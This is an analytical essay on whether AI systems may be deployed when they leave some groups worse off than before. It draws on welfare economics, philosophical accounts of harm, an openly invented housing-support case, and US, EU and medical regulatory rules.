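# May an AI deployment be permitted if it leaves some groups worse off than before?

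## The question, the terms and a worked case

Public offices, hospitals and companies increasingly use AI systems to decide who gets a benefit, whose scan needs a second look and whose application an investigator should check. Before adopting a system, someone usually compares it with whatever it would replace, often on just one or two averages. Fewer mistakes overall count in the system's favour, but it may still make more mistakes about a particular group and leave its members worse off than before. May the organisation use it anyway, and on what conditions? Economists, philosophers and human rights lawyers worked on versions of this problem long before AI, mostly in relation to taxes, public works and welfare cuts, and they disagree about the answer.

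A model's average accuracy can hide how often it misses the condition it is meant to detect. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports results for subgroups in which a medical imaging model performed unevenly. Among men with a high body-mass index, the model was right 89% of the time but detected only about 10% of actual cases, plus or minus ten percentage points. Both figures can be true if few of these men had the condition (roughly 7%, based on the model's false-alarm rate), because a model can then be right most of the time by giving nearly everyone a negative result.

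The headline measure sometimes omits the people who are left worse off. Several US states now use AI to check cases in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. They have a financial reason to do so, because under a recent law most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. That rate covers overpayments and underpayments but, as the finance writer Michael Ryan points out in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, it leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away. States measure those errors separately, so a state could lower its payment error rate while eligible families went without food aid.

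Official guidance does not settle such cases. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that the many governance frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI "lack concrete standards" and give little help in choosing between kinds of unfairness. An official comparing two sets of error rates, one better overall but worse for some people, has to find a rule elsewhere.

The usual fairness measures for AI test whether a group is worse off than other groups, not whether it is worse off than before. Amsterdam, for example, built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. A model could meet that standard while wrongly flagging every group more often than caseworkers had.

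A rule that requires equal treatment of groups can itself leave one of them worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, whose members' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. If a rule makes the bank lend to both groups at the same rate, the bank may have to lend to people in the lower-scoring group who are unlikely to repay, and that group's average score then drops. The paper calls such a drop "active harm". In its model, under a mild assumption, a bank that maximised its profit would never cause active harm.

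### Terms

A *deployment* is the use of an AI system in actual decisions about people, whether it replaces human decision-makers or only influences them. A *deployment gate* is a point at which somebody decides, using stated criteria, whether to release a system, restrict it, send it back or withdraw it.

Amsterdam faced this kind of decision about its model after a live pilot in the summer of 2023. The municipality had written in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that it would then determine whether the new method "is better for Amsterdam citizens". A flag from the model led to an investigation, which could be stressful, but not to an automatic refusal. During the pilot, investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely than before to find anything. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than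 other applicants, reversing the bias in its first version. The city shelved the system in November 2023. Its published criterion referred to citizens as a whole and included no rule for a model that did better overall but worse for one group. The city didn't need such a rule in this case, because the pilot had also missed its overall aims.

A *group* is a set of people who share a feature, such as nationality, age band or income bracket, and whose outcomes can be counted together. The *baseline* is the state of affairs against which people's situation under the deployment is compared. People disagree about which groups should count and which baseline to use.

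Three of the terms come from economics. A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person or group better off and none worse off. A *Pareto constraint* forbids a change if it would make any person, or any group, worse off. The *Kaldor–Hicks test*, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is much more permissive. It approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually compensate them.

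*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. Most people would agree that 100 euros do more good for someone who lives on 4,000 a year than for someone who lives on 14,000. Prioritarians add that a benefit that would do each of them the same amount of good matters more if it goes to the poorer person.

In human rights law, a *retrogressive measure* is a step by a state that reduces the legal protection or the actual enjoyment of a right already achieved. Warwick's *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression* gives reductions in housing support as an example. The Global Campus of Human Rights distinguishes reductions in legal guarantees from reductions in what people actually receive. An AI system that wrongly refused more applicants would leave the law unchanged, so it could be retrogressive only in the second sense.

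### The housing-support case

This case and its numbers are invented. Caseworkers at a public office decide who receives housing support, and the office is considering replacing them with an AI system. There are 10,000 eligible applicants in three groups. The errors at issue are wrongful refusals, in which the office turns away an eligible applicant.

| Group | Eligible applicants | Wrongful refusals, caseworkers | Wrongful refusals, AI system | Change | Yearly income with support (euros) | Yearly income without it (euros) |
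|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 400 (5%) | −400 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| B | 1,500 | 180 (12%) | 135 (9%) | −45 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| C | 500 | 100 (20%) | 130 (26%) | +30 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,080 (10.8%) | 665 (6.65%) | −415 | | |

A refusal costs a person in any group 6,000 euros a year. That is 30% of yearly income for a member of A, a third for a member of B and 60% for a member of C. The yearly loss from wrongful refusals falls from 6.48 million euros to 3.99 million across all applicants, but rises from 600,000 to 780,000 within C.

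Members of group C were already twice as likely as members of A to be wrongly refused under the caseworkers, and they would be about five times as likely under the AI system. Most of that increase comes from the improvement in A, which harms no one in C. If C's rate had stayed at 20%, the ratio would still have doubled from two to four. C is worse off than before because its own rate rises from 20% to 26%.

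An office that judges by the total will deploy the system because 415 fewer people will lose support they are entitled to, but an office under a group-level Pareto constraint will not, because wrongful refusals in C rise by 30. Both offices use the same figures, so better measurement would not settle their disagreement.

The table gives rates for groups and does not track individuals. At least 30 members of C would lose support that the caseworkers would have granted. The number could be higher, because the system might also approve some people the caseworkers would have refused. In A, the 400 people the system wrongly refuses need not be among the 800 the caseworkers refused. In the extreme case, all 400 would be people the caseworkers would have approved. A Pareto constraint on persons could therefore forbid the deployment even if the rate in every group had fallen.

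Researchers have built tools for decisions much like this one. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) covers 58 algorithms, of which 15 allocate resources and 31 predict risks such as becoming homeless. The review criticises how the risk models mix prediction with allocation by making a high risk score a reason to put a client first in line.

The nearest real parallel is *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, by Kube, Das and Fowler (2023). They used records of 10,043 households that had entered the homeless services of a large US metropolitan area. They predicted each household's chance of asking for help again within two years under each of four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing and short-term help to prevent homelessness. A program then reassigned households week by week, within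 the places available, to minimize the expected number of returns.

In the simulation, predicted returns fell from 2,855 to 2,611. The reassignment gave 3,522 households a service that lowered their predicted risk, left 4,388 with the service they had, and gave the remaining 2,133, or 21%, a service that raised their predicted risk. Kube and colleagues state that the reassignment is not Pareto-improving. The predictions are based on past cases in which caseworkers chose the service, so some of the estimated effects may reflect differences between households that the records do not capture.

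In that study, the households that lost had higher average monthly incomes than those that gained, about $2,009 against $872. In the invented housing-support case, the loss falls on the poorest group, which makes it harder to defend for anyone who cares how badly off the losers are. Kube and colleagues also ran the program again with a limit, so that no household's predicted risk could rise by more than five percentage points. Predicted returns then came to 2,644, which kept most of the gain, though 1,678 households still had a somewhat higher predicted risk. An office deciding whether to permit a deployment may therefore have options between the proposed system and no system at all.

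### Who has to prove what

The tests also differ in who must prove what, and to whom. An office that goes by the total has to show its managers or funders that errors fall overall. It owes group C no separate account, and proof that C loses matters only if the loss is so large that errors no longer fall overall. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the office must show that the gains are big enough to cover the losses, but likewise need not show this to the losers. A prioritarian office needs to know people's incomes as well as its own error rates, and it has to defend the extra weight it gives to the poor. Some philosophers think that the office owes a justification to each person who would lose, and that a good total does not answer that person's complaint.

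The wording of a Pareto constraint on groups determines how missing data count. They count against the deployment if the office must show that no group loses, but in its favour if an objector must show that some group does. This can decide the outcome for small groups. The invented case treats its rates as known, but a real office would have estimates. If the 20% and the 26% came from samples of 100 people each, chance alone could easily account for the gap. Outsiders may have even less data. Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often its AI tool for SNAP wrongly flags a case, so an objector there could hardly begin to prove a loss.

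Human rights law assigns the burden of proof explicitly. In a 2013 United Nations report on austerity measures, the High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that when such measures take people's rights backwards, the burden shifts to the state. The state should then show, among other things, that it has exhausted less restrictive alternatives and that the affected groups genuinely took part in the decision. It may have to show this to an international committee or a court, where a good result for its own budget office is not enough. If the housing office's deployment counts as a retrogressive measure, the office has to justify the 30 additional refusals in group C, and the 445 refusals avoided in A and B would be only part of that justification.

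## Worse off than what, and who counts as a group

Whether group C loses depends on which of three baselines we use. The *before* baseline is how people fared under the old arrangement. The *without* baseline is how they would fare from now on if the office did not deploy the system. The *entitlement* baseline is what they have a right to. The before and without baselines are the same in the housing-support table, on the assumption that caseworkers would keep refusing people at their old rates. But real services change, and then we can reach opposite conclusions depending on the baseline.

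### When the baselines disagree

Suppose experienced caseworkers are retiring, and wrongful refusals in C would rise from 20% to 30% next year if the office kept its present method. The AI system, at 26%, would leave C worse off than before but better off than without it. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a similar medical case, in which a patient with a worsening disease gets a treatment and keeps declining, but more slowly. The patient ends up worse off than before, yet the treatment helped. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant, as researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. Such a baseline can also count against a system. If new training were about to cut C's rate from 20% to 15%, a system that wrongly refused 18% would leave C better off than before but worse off than without it.

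A group that has enjoyed an advantage it had no right to can end up worse off than before and still get everything it is entitled to. Suppose the office's rules promise decisions in order of application, but clerks have been moving members of A to the front, so that A waits two weeks and everyone else waits eight. A system that follows the rules might make everyone wait three weeks. Members of A would then wait a week longer than before, but they would get exactly what the rules promise them.

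The without and entitlement baselines give different results when the alternative is bad. Suppose the office had ordered a cheap system that would have refused 35% of C, then cancelled the order in favour of the one that refuses 26%. C is better off than it would otherwise have been, but 130 eligible people in C still don't get money that the rules entitle them to. An office that judged itself only by the without baseline could make almost any system look harmless by keeping a worse plan in reserve.

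Immerman describes the counterfactual account of harm as the most popular one. On that account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the act not happened. The account faces what philosophers call the pre-emption problem. In a standard example, a man chokes somebody in a rage, and would have dismembered him if he hadn't taken a course in anger management. The choking left the victim better off than dismemberment would have, but it obviously harmed him.

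Immerman proposes asking whether the victim is worse off than if the agent had done *nothing* to him. This works for the choking case but poorly for a benefits office. If the office did nothing, no new applicant would get anything, so a wrongful refusal would count as a failure to help, not a harm. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, raise a different problem, which arises when an agent does several things at once. Alexandra kicks Brianna while singing her a song that gives more pleasure than the kick gives pain. Had Alexandra done nothing, Brianna would have missed the song, so on Immerman's account the kick was harmless. Similarly, an office could launch its system in the week it raised benefits, and a comparison with doing nothing would let the rise offset the extra refusals. The without baseline therefore has to remove only the deployment and leave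 the office's other decisions in place.

Unruh (2022) also defends the before baseline in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, which distinguishes *suffering* a harm from *being harmed by* someone. A dying patient whose doctor slows the decline is worse off than before and does suffer a harm, but the doctor did not inflict it. If the caseworkers are retiring, members of C also suffer a setback when their refusal rate goes from 20% to 26%, and they may have a claim on somebody for it. But the setback isn't a reason to reject the AI system, which made it smaller.

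Even if an office forecasts the alternative honestly, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a particular applicant. Whether the caseworkers would have approved the application may have depended on who happened to pick up the file. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes involve chance, the standard reading of "what would have happened" leaves an event's value for a person anywhere between terribly harmful and highly beneficial. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who thinks that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. The office can avoid much of this trouble by comparing chances. Whatever would have happened to any one file, applicants in C faced a 20% risk of refusal with the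 caseworkers and now face 26%.

### A definition with a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm in terms of both causation and expectation, with autonomous systems in mind. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and set a *default* utility below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person if the outcome is worse than the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

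The default lets the definition distinguish harm from a mere failure to benefit. If Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect clubs and so suffers no harm. If Robin has caddied for Batman for years and received a set every season, the default changes, and Robin is harmed when Batman keeps the clubs. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Under the definition, this is a disagreement about the default,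 which no further fact about the scan would settle.

The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In another example, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could also have alerted him and let him steer around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Members of C could raise a similar objection if an office compared only "the system for everyone" with "caseworkers for everyone", because it could also use the system for A and B and keep caseworkers for C.

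"Caused" has a broad meaning here. If a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, the heart attack killed him even though he would have died anyway. The definition gives this result because it holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. The same reasoning applies to an eligible applicant whom the AI system refuses and the caseworkers would also have refused. If we imagine the system away but hold fixed that the caseworkers did not refuse this person, the applicant gets support, so the deployment caused the refusal. With support as the default, the system therefore harms all 665 people it wrongly refuses, and the caseworkers likewise harmed all 1,080 people they wrongly refused.

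Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object that the definition is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. The objection has force for an office choosing between two methods. The counts of 665 and 1,080 measure how many people each method fails, but they don't identify which people the switch leaves worse off.

### Active and relative harm

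Liu and colleagues' model of bank lending uses both the before and without baselines. A lending policy causes *active harm* if a group's average credit score falls below what it was before. It causes *relative harm* if the average ends up lower than it would have under the policy that maximises the bank's profit. A group can suffer relative harm even if its average rises. If the profit-maximising policy would have raised the average by five points and a fairness rule raises it by two, the group is better off than before but worse off than it would have been without the rule.

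The model's *outcome curve* shows where each kind of harm begins. It plots the change in the group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve starts at zero, when no one gets a loan, and rises because the first loans go to the people most likely to repay. It peaks, then falls as loans go to people more likely to default. Active harm begins where the curve drops below zero.

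The paper assumes that any loan worth making for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score, so the profit-maximising bank stops at or before the peak. Past the peak there is normally a second lending rate that does the group as much good as the bank's own choice. Between the two rates, the group does better than it would under the bank's choice. Above the second rate it suffers relative harm, and at still higher rates active harm as well. Lending less than the profit-maximising bank also causes relative harm. A rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay can cause this relative harm to a disadvantaged group that it is meant to protect.

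### What the comparison measures

Credit scores are one possible measure, and a different measure can reverse the verdict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer late-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well after deployment as it did before. If the hospital monitored only predictive performance, it would consider the model a success. It could detect the harm by comparing patients'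 survival with survival under the old treatment policy.

In the housing-support case, C does worse on both error rates and income. Its members' average yearly income, including those the office wrongly refuses, falls from 8,800 to 8,440 euros. But if the system also cut the wait for a first payment from ten weeks to two, and the office did not pay arrears, the average member of C would receive about 4,270 euros in support in the first year instead of 3,880. C would then be better off financially that year, even though the office would wrongly refuse more of its members and leave them with no support.

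*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate effect, such as a drug's toxicity. In one of its examples, half the population loses directly and gains indirectly, the other half does the reverse, and nobody ends up worse off overall. Whether a gain may cancel a loss depends on what the comparison is meant to protect. If the aim is to raise average income, faster payment can offset a higher refusal rate, but it doesn't help an applicant who had a right to support and didn't get it.

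The number of people left worse off also depends on whether the rule concerns risk, results or legal rights. Before anyone applies, all 500 members of C face a refusal risk six percentage points higher, so all 500 are worse off under a rule against raising anyone's risk. Under a rule about results, at most 130 are worse off, since only the people the system refused can have lost support because of it. Under a rule about legal rights, there might be none, since the conditions for getting support have not changed.

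### Which groups

The choice of groups can decide the case even when the figures stay the same. Suppose the office merged B and C into one group of applicants on less than 19,000 euros a year. The caseworkers wrongly refused 280 of these 2,000 people, or 14%, and the system wrongly refuses 265, or 13.25%. Both groups in the new table improve, so a Pareto constraint on groups now permits the deployment, although C is still worse off than before.

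Splitting a group can instead reveal a loss. Suppose A contains 400 self-employed people, of whom the caseworkers refused 40 and the system refuses 100. Refusals among the other 7,600 members fall from 760 to 300. Refusals in A as a whole still fall from 800 to 400, but the self-employed are worse off. Whenever the same people are in both comparisons, a deployment that harms none of the finer groups also harms none of the coarser groups made by merging them. The reverse does not hold, so every split makes the constraint stricter or leaves it unchanged. If each applicant is a group of one, the rule becomes a Pareto constraint on persons. With real data, some small groups would also appear worse off by chance.

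An office can merge groups until none of them loses, and an objector can split them until one does, so somebody has to justify how finely the groups are divided, preferably before seeing the results. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) offers a check that depends less on a hand-picked list of groups. It uses people's observable characteristics to estimate the average change for the worst-affected part of the population, such as the worst-affected fifth. If that estimate is negative while the overall average is positive, large gains may be hiding losses, and the same method can identify the groups that lose. The worst-affected fifth of *individuals* do at least as badly as this estimate, because group averages hide differences within each group.

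### How many people lose

The office's rates limit how many people can lose, even in a group that improves. Suppose a group's error rate changes from *p* to *q*, and both methods would refuse a share *s* of the group. Everyone the system refuses either would also have been refused under the old method or is newly refused, so the newly refused share is *q* − *s*.

The share *s* cannot be larger than either *p* or *q*, so the newly refused share is at least *q* minus the smaller of *p* and *q*, which equals max(0, *q* − *p*). Everyone newly refused is among the people the system refuses, a share of *q*, and also among the people the caseworkers would have approved, a share of 1 − *p*. The newly refused share is therefore at most min(*q*, 1 − *p*).

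| Group | Old error rate | New error rate | Fewest newly refused | Most newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 0 | 400 |
| B | 12% | 9% | 0 | 135 |
| C | 20% | 26% | 30 | 130 |
| All | 10.8% | 6.65% | 30 | 665 |

Both ends of the range fit the office's figures, so the rates alone cannot show how many people are newly refused. If the number is 30, the system refuses nobody in A or B whom the caseworkers would have approved. If it is 665, the system approves all 1,080 people the caseworkers refused and refuses 665 whom they approved. If the two methods made their mistakes independently within each group, the number would be about 583.

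Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even an unlimited randomised experiment leaves the share of people harmed unknown, except in degenerate cases, because each person gets only one version. If half of the users shown a website's old version click, and half of those shown the new version do too, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to start clicking and the other half to stop. Yan and colleagues point out that averages for subgroups have the same problem, since they still don't compare two outcomes for the same person.

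Counting subgroups separately can narrow the range, however. With the pooled rates in the table's last row, the minimum number of newly refused applicants would be zero. It is 30 only because the office counted C separately, and counting the self-employed in A separately would raise it by another 60, to 90. Finer groups can also lower the maximum. Suppose C contains 100 people without a fixed address, of whom the caseworkers refused 80 and the system refuses 90. At most 20 of them can be newly refused, because the caseworkers approved only 20. Refusals among the other 400 members of C rise from 20 to 40, so at most 40 of them can be newly refused, and the maximum for C falls from 130 to 60. With both splits, the range for all applicants shrinks from 30–665 to 90–595.

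Kallus applied the method to an experiment in France that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one, and measured whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average, so a policymaker might do it, especially if it saved money. Based on the overall rates alone, the share of people harmed by the move could be as low as zero. When Kallus also used what was known about each person beforehand, the lower limit on that share rose above zero, and so did its confidence bound. This means some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling. The method can't identify them individually, but it can identify the kinds of people for whom the average effect is negative.

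Unlike Kallus's experimenters, the housing office can have the caseworkers and the system judge the same files, check who was eligible, and count the people whom only the system refuses. This gives the number directly for those files, although another caseworker might have decided differently. It would not show later consequences, such as how many of those people would have kept their homes with the support.

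Counting losers can also mislead an office that updates its system several times. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. An office that compared each version only with the previous one could therefore approve every update and still leave most people worse off than they were at the start.

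Sawant and Stensrud prefer to judge treatments by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, which always ranks options consistently. But their illustrative scale, which runs from one point for death to six for a full cure without side effects, gives all three options a score of 3.5, even though one patient in six dies without treatment and none dies with either antibiotic. They note that a different scale could give more weight to avoiding death, so the office would still have to decide how much each loss matters. The office could guard against drift more simply by comparing every version with the original arrangement as well as with the previous one.

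### Unjust baselines

A "before" baseline seems to protect whatever advantages people already have. Members of A, who used to jump the queue, could use it to block a fair queue. It also does little for people who were already treated badly. If the AI system had left C's refusal rate at 20%, C would have had no complaint by this baseline, although one eligible member in five would still go without support. Unruh gives the extreme case of someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so suffers no harm by a test that only compares her with her past. Unruh therefore counts a person as suffering harm if their well-being is lower than before *or* if they are badly off in absolute terms.

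A baseline of what would happen without the deployment can carry old injustice forward too. In Liu and colleagues' model, a profit-maximising bank that underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays will lend that group too little. Relative harm is then measured against a policy that already lends the group too little.

A natural reply is to set the baseline by what people were entitled to. A's loss of its place in the queue then does not count, because A had no right to it, while C's old refusals do, because eligible people have a right to support. This works well where a law or a settled rule states what people are owed. Elsewhere, people tend to rely on expectations, which often come from past practice. Robin's claim to golf clubs rests on having received them every year, and A's members might make the same argument about their place in the queue, in which case the entitlement baseline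 would bring back the advantage it was supposed to remove.

Using entitlements as the baseline can also hide losses that are real but justified. Immerman rejects defining harm as leaving someone worse off than if the agent had met its obligations and done no more. His counterexample is a parent who has to throw a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler. The parent does what duty requires, but the dog is still harmed. By the same reasoning, an office that ends queue-jumping should record that A now waits longer, then explain why A cannot object. If the office used entitlements to decide whether there was a loss, it would have no reason to notice a member of A who had signed a lease expecting an answer within two weeks.

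Entitlements alone also cannot settle the choice between caseworkers and system, because both deny support to eligible people, the caseworkers 1,080 times and the system 665 times. Counting violations favours the system, but that is the total-benefit test again, applied to rights. The office still needs the without baseline to identify who loses from the change, and entitlements to judge whether they had a right to what they lost. The unjust-baseline objection does not help the office in the housing-support case as first described, because C already had the worst position of the three groups, and the 30 or more members who newly lose support were all eligible for it.

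## How deployment decisions weigh total benefit, and what totals have hidden

An office that has chosen its groups and its baseline still needs a decision rule. The simplest is to add up the gains and losses and deploy if the sum is positive. Official rules are seldom this explicit, and most require that benefits outweigh risks or that the remaining risk be acceptable. They differ in whose benefits count, whether one group's loss can stop a release, and who decides.

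### Two sets of rules for US agencies

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required federal agencies to write an impact assessment before using AI that affected people's rights or safety. If "the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency was not supposed to use the system. The benefits were those to the agency's mission, and OMB's examples were lower costs, shorter waits and less risk to life. An agency could therefore count its own savings alongside the public's gains.

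The memorandum also had separate rules about groups, which required agencies to test whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. Agencies had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that would "decrease equity as a result of the government's use of the AI". The last phrase is unusual for an AI rule because it requires comparing equity with and without the system. If an agency could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination against a protected class, it had to stop using the system for its decisions.

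If the housing office were a US federal agency, it could easily argue that 415 fewer wrongful refusals overall outweigh 30 more in group C. It would probably still have to respond to C's widening disadvantage, for example by keeping caseworkers for C. But federal discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race and age, not poverty. If low income were all that set C apart, C's loss could have stopped the system only if officials had judged the risk to rights to be above "an acceptable level", which they would have had to set themselves.

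In April 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It keeps the impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions about access to housing. Agencies must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", so the current method is the baseline. They must also describe the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The list of required practices no longer includes weighing benefits against risks or testing for disparities between demographic groups. Agencies no longer have to consult affected communities and need only let the public send feedback, "where appropriate". They must still stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

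Under both memorandums, the agency itself decides. M-25-21 requires a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer can object but has no veto. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who must sign, and OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at "the lowest appropriate level". In the housing office, one person could record C's loss, another could comment on it and a third could sign, without anyone having to explain why C should bear it.

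Both memorandums also let an agency's chief AI officer waive some requirements if meeting them would unacceptably impede critical operations or "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". The second condition is another judgment about totals. The Department of Homeland Security's new directive goes further, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), by letting the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, even a ban on a particular use. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. The department also removed or edited earlier language about equity and underserved communities.

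An agency can also decide that a system isn't high-impact. In August 2026, the federal personnel office took the view that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which requires closer risk management (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). A rejected applicant might reasonably ask how much a system has to influence a decision before it becomes a principal basis for it.

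### Acceptable risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act is based on risk and gives benefits no formal role. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must reduce these risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

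Because the Act requires a judgment on each hazard, it could protect a single group. A developer that listed "wrongful refusal of applicants in C" as a hazard would have to judge a 26% refusal rate acceptable, whatever happened in A and B. A developer that listed only "wrongful refusal" would assess a rate that falls from 10.8% to 6.65%. As with a Pareto constraint on groups, the result depends on how finely someone divides the population. The Act does require developers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

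The phrase "is judged" does not specify who judges. For most high-risk categories, developers check their own compliance, although some public bodies that use the systems must separately assess the effects on fundamental rights. Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If C's refusals came from badly kept municipal records, the developer might argue that the duty did not cover them.

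The AI Act's first draft would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the draft as unworkable. They wanted judgments about which risks are acceptable to take account of costs and benefits, and to involve more of the people with a stake in them. The final text is milder but still gives no measure of acceptability, so it neither permits nor forbids an official to count the 415 avoided refusals in the system's favour.

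The rule doesn't yet bind developers of these systems. The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 without changing what they require for risk management (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

### Medical devices and frontier models

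Medical regulators weigh benefits and risks more explicitly, and are usually independent of the organisation that wants to sell the product. US regulations treat a device as safe when its "probable benefits to health" outweigh "any probable risks", for the people and uses its maker intends. European law requires risks that are acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". Both compare risks with health benefits, so a hospital's savings do not offset the harm from a missed tumour.

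The evidence about "the patient" consists mostly of averages over many patients. A regulator that finds a bad result in one subgroup can narrow the approved use, but only if someone has examined that subgroup. For example, the imaging model that detected only about 10% of cases among men with a high body-mass index could be approved for everyone else. Most AI devices in the US also reach the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A weakness that both devices share for the same patients need not count against the new one.

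The companies that build the most capable general models set their own release rules and revise them often. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's definition of severe harm included "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". The frameworks set conditions for containing extreme risks, but none required a model to produce a minimum total benefit. Thirty wrongful refusals of housing support would be far too small a harm to block a release under any of them, though other company policies might cover it.

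All three companies kept the decision in-house. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advised, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards. This reasoning uses a *without* baseline, in which the company's own release adds less danger if the danger would exist anyway.

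### The case for adding up

Deciding by totals starts from equal concern for each person, though it can look callous towards group C. If the office keeps its caseworkers to spare C the 30 additional refusals, it wrongly refuses 445 more people in A and B. Those people are harder to picture because nothing about their situation changes, but each of them loses 6,000 euros a year, as a member of C would. A defender of totals can ask why 30 people should count for more than 445.

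The economist John Harsanyi gave a version of this argument in the 1950s. Someone choosing between the two methods without knowing which of the 10,000 applicants they are would have a 10.8% chance of a wrongful refusal with the caseworkers and a 6.65% chance with the system, so they should choose the system if they want to avoid a refusal. The argument is weaker when the same loss harms some people more than others, as it does here because C's members are much poorer. But a total can account for this if it measures harm to people's lives instead of counting refusals.

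An office that judges by total benefit also has a reason to look for groups that lose. If it used the system for A and B and kept caseworkers for C, it would wrongly refuse 400 + 135 + 100 = 635 people, 30 fewer than if it used the system for everyone. Under the total-benefit test, it should therefore reject the original proposal whenever this split is lawful and cheap enough. Maximizing the total conflicts with protecting each group only when helping C makes the other groups worse off, and an office that compares just two options may never find out whether that is the case.

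Hicks offered a further defence of the Kaldor–Hicks test in 1941. He thought that if a society consistently makes changes whose gains exceed their losses, almost everyone will probably end up better off after enough time, because people who lose from one change gain from others. On this view, the test is easier to accept because later gains make up for the compensation that losers don't receive.

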